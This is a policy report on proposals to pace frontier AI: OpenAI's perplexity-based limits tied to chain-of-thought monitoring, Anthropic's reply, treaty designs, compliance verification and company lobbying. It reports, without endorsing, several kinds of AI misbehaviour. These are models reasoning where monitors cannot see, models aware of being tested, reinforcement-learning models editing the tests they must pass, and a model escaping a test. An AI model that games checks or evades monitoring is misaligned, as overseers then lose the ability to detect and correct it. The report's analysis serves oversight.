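- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write down no reasoning at all.

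The last change helps explain the measure he proposed next. If a model can work out a harmful plan without writing anything down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning won't find the plan. A limit on pretraining would restrict the kind of ability these monitors are least able to detect.

### What perplexity measures

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is what models learn to do in pretraining.

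Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

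log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this number. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.84. The perplexity is *e*^0.84, or about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

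OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, measured on text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The perplexities below are calculated from the formula.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
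| The window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

New abilities have come with these seemingly small differences. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a progression from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity, then to open problems in mathematics. Pachocki does not know what abilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window and suspects that nobody may be testing for them yet. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more aware of when they are being trained or tested.

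OpenAI could go from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, and to 0.68 in about six, if the recent rate of improvement continues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the older rate, OpenAI would need roughly three years. The trend is based on about a dozen models, only some of them from 2026, so the shorter estimate is rough.

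### A limit tied to monitoring

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a sufficient milestone. Developers would set a first limit, specify concretely what they must achieve before passing it, and then set further limits. He also wanted them to have shared norms for evaluating models and challenging each other's safety cases by the time anyone first used models in the newly permitted capability range.

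He did not say where the first limit should be, and he presented the 0.68 to 0.70 window only as the range in which he expects new abilities. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy, at least in general terms. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. They propose two principles, quoted in Downes (2026): there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

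According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argue that cautious developers fall behind without shared rules, and cite the cost of OpenAI's September pause.

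They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. This is the closest either company comes to a red line in these proposals, because it does not lapse after a set date or milestone. But like a ban on uncontrollable AI, it would be hard to enforce.

Downes thinks the two principles are a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers agree on a number and a milestone, because they would then have to stop at a definite point. But no company can break the rule until somebody decides where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify any of these.

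### Why scores do not compare across companies

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. This can reverse a comparison. Suppose two companies test their models on the same text:

| | Tokens in the text | Log-perplexity per token | Total for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 1,300 | 0.90 | 1,170 |
| Second company | 1,700 | 0.70 | 1,190 |

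The second company's model has the better score per token, but its total is higher, which means it gave the whole text a lower probability and is a slightly worse predictor. It scores well per token because it splits the text into more pieces, many of which are easy to predict from the preceding piece. Under a common limit of 0.75 per token, the second company would have to stop, while the first, which has the better model, could continue.

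Real gaps can be larger. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, by Playcode, a company that sells coding tools, reports that one file of code came to 681 tokens for GPT-5 models and 1,178 for Claude's newest tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a GPT model scored 0.90 per token on that file, its total would be 613. A Claude model that predicted the file equally well would have the same total, but its score per token would be 613 ÷ 1,178, or 0.52. The gap is smaller on ordinary English, about 1.4 to one.

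Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day the essay appeared. A naive rule would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit than OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was easy. They seem right about the adjustment. If the text in the table has 5,000 characters, dividing the totals by 5,000 gives 0.234 and 0.238 per character, which puts the companies in the correct order. But part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the first draft is unfair to them.

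The choice of text is a harder problem. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure on their own private code. Converting units can't make those results comparable, because some code is easier to predict than other code. An outside evaluator could run the same test on a secret text at every company, which would also stop a developer from choosing a text that made its model look weak. But developers would have to give the evaluator access to their raw pretrained models, which they rarely release.

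### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. His overriding aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

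The first is that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the scores that Kaplan used from Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
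| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ by 15.5 points even though their losses are almost identical. A loss limit set between those of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback is that companies could cheat. Kaplan thinks they could evade the limit by changing training in ways that worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most measures unless a company deliberately sabotages its score. Embedded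 evaluators would help because they could ask a training team why it had made a change that worsened the loss.

Kaplan's most important objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning takes place in artificial environments, and if one of them has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. For example, a coding task that lets the model edit the tests it must pass may reward it for editing them. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

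Kaplan and Pachocki seem worried about different dangers. A cap on pretraining limits what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, which chain-of-thought monitors cannot detect. Capability from reinforcement learning depends more on written reasoning, so monitors have a better chance of detecting it, but that training can also teach the model bad habits. Pachocki reports that these monitors are becoming less reliable, which weakens the case for his cap. But his phrase "other measurements" leaves room for a limit on reinforcement learning, so Kaplan's objection is decisive only against a rule that uses loss alone.

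Kaplan recommends tracking three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's proposed wait.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, the chart in his disclosure also includes three models from August, September and November that Anthropic has not released. A rule that applied only at release would not cover the November model, which scores significantly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

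The exchange is a modest example of Amodei's "race to the top", although this time OpenAI went first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing its figures and said this was more than Anthropic had done. Anthropic published its own less than two weeks later. But a company gives up much less by publishing a chart than by stopping a training run, so we can infer little from this about whether the companies would match each other's restraint.

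### How much a cap on perplexity would slow progress

Ivanov tested how much models improve when their perplexity stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusting the scores for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula to predict a model's score on a general capability index from its perplexity and release date.

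At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year that the best models with public weights gained overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov is not sure the 52 percent estimate would hold under a cap. His models come from a period without one, when developers could improve both stages of training. With a cap, they would move staff and computing power to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan predicts, and capability might rise faster than 52 percent of the old rate. Still, halving the pace is better than doing nothing, and Ivanov points out that it may even be the right amount of slowing.

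Some critics thought OpenAI's curve might look steep because recent models train more on code and OpenAI tests on code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, since they were similar for code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. They also suggest that a shared test would not depend heavily on the exact choice of text, at least for models with public weights.

Progress could also build up while a limit is in place. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's point that companies could find better training methods in the meantime, then apply them all at once when the limit moved. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, therefore argues that pacing has to restrict AI research as well as the resulting models. He prefers caps on computing power or delays before deployment.

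A cap on computing power can also miss advanced models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would not have covered them. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using computers more efficiently. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

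### The two companies' proposals compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model much stronger than earlier ones | A first limit, at a level still to be chosen |
| What lets a developer continue | The end of a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, unless the government blocks the training | A milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors |
| Measure | Loss, capability after training, evasion of monitors, and AI's effect on the speed of research | Perplexity and other measurements |
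| Checker | Embedded evaluators and outside auditors | Unnamed in November; Pachocki's September essay suggests auditors |
| Enforcer | The US government | Unnamed in November; the September essay suggests auditors, agencies or international bodies |
| Role of law | A federal statute as a minimum, with voluntary steps beforehand | An industry standard; Altman also welcomes a federal framework |

Anthropic has the more developed plan for who would check compliance and who would enforce the limits. The evaluators in its plan already work at one company, and Amodei wants a law that would place them at the others. OpenAI's proposal could be stricter in one respect, because its limit would last as long as monitoring fell short, while Anthropic's waiting period would end after a few months.

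The parts could be combined. Embedded evaluators could measure perplexity on the same text at every company, and a monitoring milestone would give them something definite to assess during the wait. Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to settle what counts as success. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe. If he is right, an honest evaluator might have to keep a limit in place for years, while the companies had a strong commercial incentive to argue that a weaker monitor was good enough.

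## What an international treaty would require of AI companies

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is the most detailed treaty design. It proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Companies could keep selling their existing AI, but they could not train more capable general-purpose models until the coalition decided that doing so was safe, which could take decades. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed would instead let a developer move on to a stronger model after a wait or a milestone.

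### Chips, training runs and inspectors

The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. It suggests two limits, which the parties could adjust:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a company needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

The upper limit is deliberately cautious. MIRI argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so governments should set the limit well below that point.

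Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10²² operations to train a new translation model. It would apply for approval and let inspectors observe the run. The inspectors would check that the company used only approved training methods, for example from a published list. If they found a new algorithm, they would treat it as evidence of prohibited research.

The draft also controls hardware, because inspectors cannot count operations without knowing where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. A company would have to report its chips and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. Governments would check its report against sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. MIRI rejects voluntary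 registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

The hardware limit and the training limits fit together fairly well. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could therefore carry out an unapproved run of 10²² operations in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the absolute limit of 10²⁴.

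| What the draft would require of a company | The closest thing companies have accepted or proposed |
|---|---|
| Report its chips and keep them in monitored facilities | Nothing in the five joint pledges |
| Train nothing above 10²⁴ operations | OpenAI's proposed limit based on perplexity, which has no number yet |
| Give inspectors continuing physical access to its chips | Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who have access like an employee's |
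| Stop research that leads towards superintelligence | Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

### Why the draft also stops research

A limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, developers would need only 1/243 as many. Sixteen chips that now need five years to match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then do it in about a week. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits, and would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

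Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A method unrelated to current ones might cut the computing power needed much further.

MIRI's draft agreement prohibits research that advances frontier AI or makes compliance harder to verify. A frontier developer would have to close or redirect many of its research teams, though its staff could still work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban still looks like the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can't monitor researchers' private conversations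 the way they can count chips.

A company that broke the rules would face punishment in its own country. If a state refused to join, or sheltered a secret project, coalition members would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. They could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means.

MIRI thought the draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but would become less effective as AI advanced. It warned that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the draft is already out of date in this respect, and companies might have to accept limits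 on how they use models they have already built.

### How the limits would end

MIRI lists some conditions under which the coalition might lift the restrictions, such as years of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work, but it leaves the details open. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes those details as its starting point, because governments will want to know how an agreement ends before they join it.

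Finke considers a milder treaty, in which NATO members and China limit the computing power used in each training run but do not ban research. Models would keep improving through better data and algorithms, and the parties would raise the limit in steps. Finke also assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Most of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed deal with a state that wants to leave early, but none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI treaty by four criteria, in order of importance: whether the conditions track the real danger, whether they leave states enough control over their own affairs, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

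Companies make the most important criterion hard to satisfy because they would have a great deal of money at stake and would try to meet the condition for raising the limit whether or not the danger had passed. If the parties agreed to raise the limit once developers could reliably monitor their models, every developer would have an incentive to build a monitor that passed the official test and little incentive to find the monitor's flaws.

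A fixed expiry date avoids arguments about whether the condition for ending the treaty has been met. But if companies expected the treaty to lapse, they could spend its last year preparing for a burst of development, and they would know when to lobby against renewal. A council of experts might track the danger better, but governments could disagree with its judgement and would be less likely to join a treaty that let it decide. Finke also considers giving the council a narrower task, such as judging solutions to a list of open safety problems, as mathematicians judge claims to a prize.

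Finke recommends combining limits for a fixed period with conditions for safe development. A new organisation, founded when the period began, would then specify those conditions. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to catch up, members would have time to respond before it could use them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

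MIRI and Finke disagree mainly about which failure is more likely. MIRI believes that anyone who builds superintelligence too early endangers everyone, so a treaty that a major power can leave in four months offers little protection. Finke argues that states are more likely to stay out of a treaty, or cheat on it, if it has no plausible exit. Companies would find Finke's version much easier to accept because it resembles OpenAI's idea of a limit that rises when developers reach a safety milestone.

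### Checking compliance without exposing a model

AI companies have good reason to fear inspectors, because a copied set of model weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival and an inspector might work for a foreign government. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support work on tools to address this problem. Some of the basic ideas go back to 2020, when researchers from OpenAI and Google joined academics in calling for ways to make AI development verifiable.

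Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the current approach. The parties agree on a short list of claims that outsiders can check, and the company keeps everything else secret, including its weights, training data and customer data. The claims might be that:

- a group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones
- the model on those chips is a particular model that has passed agreed tests
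- a training run is following agreed code and data.

One way to check such claims is recomputation, in which inspectors repeat a sample of the company's work. A system might operate like this:

1. Inspectors attach a network tap, a device that copies the data entering and leaving a rack of chips.
2. The company records a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, so the company cannot rewrite its records later.
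3. Inspectors choose some batches at random.
4. A separate machine inside the company's building, which both sides have examined, repeats the work with the declared model.
5. The machine reports whether the results match, and the inspectors receive nothing else.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. If 1 percent of a company's batches were illicit, a random sample of 69 would have an even chance of including at least one illicit batch, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Inspectors who sampled 300 would catch the company about 95 percent of the time. In the simple game described earlier, a chance of detection well below that is enough to deter a company from racing.

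These figures apply only to chips that have a tap. A company could pass every check in its declared data centre and train a prohibited model in a secret warehouse. MIRI therefore insists on finding existing chips first. It expects that if inspectors did not know where the chips were, owners could defeat most remote checks, for instance by refusing to update their software.

| Method | What it could establish | State of development |
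|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records, reporting duties and inspections | How many chips a company has and where they are | Available now, though nobody has applied them on this scale |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether staff are doing prohibited research | Available now, but dependent on people's honesty |
| Recomputation with network taps | Whether chips did the work the company declared | A pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips |
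| Power analysis | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Research |
| Memory wipes and proof of erasure | Whether a company has hidden data or a second model on the chips | Research |
| Tamper-resistant controls built into chips | What each chip is doing, without frequent visits | Research |

Amodo is building the pilot system, so it has a commercial interest in presenting verification as feasible. Better evidence may come from the start-up Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. But a method that withstands these tests on a few racks might still fail in a data centre with many thousands of chips.

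MIRI's research ban would also be harder to reconcile with trade secrets than its limit on computing power. A machine can confirm that two hashes match without revealing anything. But somebody has to read the code to decide whether a training method is new, and unpublished methods are among the things a developer most wants to hide. The parties could give this job to a small international staff bound by secrecy, but the developer would have to trust them.

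### Why Anthropic supports coordination but not a general pause

Most American developers have endorsed international coordination only in broad terms, as Altman and Pachocki did. Anthropic's position is more developed, but its parts are also the hardest to reconcile.

In the third step of Amodei's plan, the United States and other democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He wants developers to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead in AI.

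Anthropic has long tied safety to that lead. In a 2025 submission on export controls, it argued that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", possibly by 2027. It has since set out two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and that export controls protect it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, the company's support for stronger chip controls set it apart from Microsoft and from Nvidia, which sells the chips.

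America's small lead over China explains why Anthropic wants both chip controls and coordination. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, but Finke puts the lead at only about seven months. If the United States slowed down alone, it would lose its lead well before it had gained a year. The rest of the time has to come from slower progress in China, either because China agrees to slow down or because its developers cannot get enough chips.

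MIRI similarly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It therefore concludes that every country has to stop, while Anthropic concludes that the United States should slow down only as much as it can without losing its lead.

They also disagree about how long safety research will take. Anthropic is working on using AI to do alignment research, which could produce years of results in much less time. MIRI accepts that this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but calls it "an irresponsible gamble" because the first models able to help might be too weak to solve the hard problems or too untrustworthy to rely on. Pacing makes sense if a year or two is enough for the research, and a halt of several decades would then forgo enormous benefits, including the medical advances that Amodei hopes for. If the research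 needs more time than that, pacing would delay the disaster but not prevent it.

### Do export controls make agreement harder?

An agreement would require China to open its data centres to inspectors and accept limits while it was behind in AI. Export controls are meant to keep it behind, so Beijing has reason to see the proposal as a trap.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the leading country would control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a related criticism of the common view in Washington that whichever country first develops human-level AI wins.

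Export controls may also make verification harder. Anthropic warned in 2025 that China could smuggle chips through third countries. If it did, a treaty would require Chinese companies to declare chips they were never supposed to have. They would have a strong incentive not to, and inspectors would most need to find those undeclared chips.

Export controls let the United States offer access to advanced chips in return for accepting inspection, which could be a powerful reward if chips matter as much as Chinese companies say. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. Liang also said that because of the restrictions, Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power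 to get the same results. In 2025 a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem.

Whether export controls help therefore depends on what would end them. MIRI's draft agreement also uses export controls, but mainly against countries that haven't joined, so a government could hope to escape them by joining. The controls Anthropic supports are aimed at China, whose cooperation the third step most needs, and Anthropic defends them chiefly as a way to preserve the American lead. Anthropic could ease the tension by specifying which restrictions the United States should lift and what verified restraint it should require in return.

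### What Chinese developers have signed

Liang and the Tencent executive were complaining about American restrictions. Their remarks do not reveal whether they would accept a treaty that limited everyone.

Z.ai has gone further than other Chinese developers by signing both the Seoul commitments and the Global Call. This suggests that some developers outside the West want limits too, though it may be weak evidence, because a company behind the leaders has something to gain from a rule that slows everyone down. A Chinese developer would have little say over a treaty. In MIRI's design, the US and Chinese governments would sit on the council that runs the agreement, and each would enforce the rules on its own companies.

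### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China are still a long way from such a treaty. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". The difference is harmless in a statement about talks, but a treaty would have to settle it, because MIRI's draft restricts work towards superintelligence in the strict sense, while the Trump administration uses the term for AI of any kind.

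Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent still said in November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

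The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip export restrictions just before the meeting. So export controls do not prevent every kind of agreement, but this one required very little of either country.

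The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear, for example, whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have justified a call to Beijing.

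The published statements give companies no role, although the channel depends on them. If a model escapes from a test, its developer will usually know before any government does. The US task force on AI has told American companies to report incidents, which gives the US government a way to find out. A company may still hesitate if its report could reach a foreign government, since describing how a model escaped might reveal weaknesses in the company's security.

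This arrangement resembles the start of MIRI's staged proposal, which begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds limits on training only later.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

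- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail comes closest to a red line, but none of the four sets a capability limit or prohibits a particular act. The compact would require much less of a company than either treaty design, though its demand for independent checks could still be significant. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said the experts might be embedded in the companies, as Anthropic's evaluators are.

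Companies have already influenced the plan. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before announcing the guardrails on 30 November, and planned to speak to Altman. He told MPs that some people in the leading labs thought intervention was necessary and worried that progress was speeding up without guardrails. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, was less sure that the companies would cooperate. He complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

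For now, the British government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent testing by its AI Security Institute. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

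Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. If the G20 talks stall, developers in Britain could have neither an international rule nor a dedicated national law to follow.

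## Company support for and opposition to binding law

An AI treaty would apply to companies through national law, so their record on existing laws and bills that nearly passed is good evidence of how they would respond to one. Most large developers say they favour regulation in general. They disagree much more about particular bills, and some have changed position since 2024.

| Company | California's SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | US federal law (2026) |
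|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Guarded support after amendments | Signed | Supported | Wants mandatory testing and government power to block a release |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Wanted other frameworks to count instead, then asked for a tougher law | Wants mandatory rules, but with an evaluator that cannot block a release |
| Google | Opposed | Signed, with complaints | Unclear | Unclear |
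| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Soft support | Its chief executive drafted the voluntary White House Accord |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | Signed one chapter of three | Unclear | Unclear |

### The EU AI Act and its code

Developers lobbied over the EU AI Act well before it passed. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later published, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and the French start-up Mistral lobbied for light regulation. Legislators kept the binding duties and added a code to explain how to meet them.

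The code appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes are those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code.

Meta refused to sign the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Mistral had joined Airbus and other European companies the same month in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years.

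xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. That chapter comes closest to red lines, since signatories must decide in advance which risks they will not accept. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers disclose their training data, which the company called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. So a company can fight one binding rule hard because it threatens its data, and accept another that limits dangerous models.

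The Act still applies to Meta despite its refusal. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for that power.

Governments did most of the arguing over the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it is weaker evidence of what individual companies wanted. The United States and some allies wanted it to cover public bodies but not private companies. Under the compromise, each country must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government that prefers voluntary commitments can therefore join without passing a law that binds its AI developers.

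### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California came close to passing a much stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut a model down. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* lists further duties, including outside audits, statements of compliance and incident reports to the state's attorney general.

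OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Musk supported it, though he called it a tough decision. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several, such as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, according to a news story reposted by techyes.

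Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened in the state debate, an unusual step (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed the bill. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency.

Legislators weakened SB 53 as well. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists these amendments, among others:

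- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they result in harm.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They send the state a confidential summary.

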